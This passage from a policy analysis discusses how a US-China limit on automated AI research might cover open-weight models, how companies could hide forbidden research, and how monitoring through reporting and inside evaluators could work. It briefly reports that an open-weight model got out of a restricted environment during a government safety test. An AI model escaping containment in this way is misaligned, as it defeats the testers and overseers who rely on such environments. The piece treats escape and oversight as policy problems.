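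Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a more immediate problem because nobody can recall them. Several of the best are Chinese. In August one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a restricted environment during a test by the British AI Security Institute. If an open-weight model became good enough to do AI research, any group with enough chips could use it, regardless of what the two governments had agreed.

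A matched limit would therefore eventually have to cover the release of such models. That would be a concession for China, which promotes open models abroad. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used a Chinese one to investigate the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had been less helpful. A delay before release, long enough for tests and repairs, would be easier for China to accept than a ban.

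### Driving the work out of sight

A limit gives companies a reason to hide whatever it forbids. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish on automated research could become evidence of a violation, so the companies might stop publishing them or define "automated research" more narrowly. Foreign governments could then know less about the companies' automated research than they do now.

Hidden research would still be slower than open research. A company would have to spread it over small clusters or disguise it as work for customers, and keep it secret from most of its own staff. This would be a serious handicap today, but a smaller one once AI agents have replaced most of the staff who might leak it.

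Governments could reduce the problem by requiring the companies to keep reporting on their research as a condition of the limit. IFP recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and public reporting on automated research, and Amodei's evaluators could check the reports from inside the companies. According to CNA, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies and instead relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. If only American companies had evaluators, China would learn much more about American compliance than the United States would learn about Chinese compliance.
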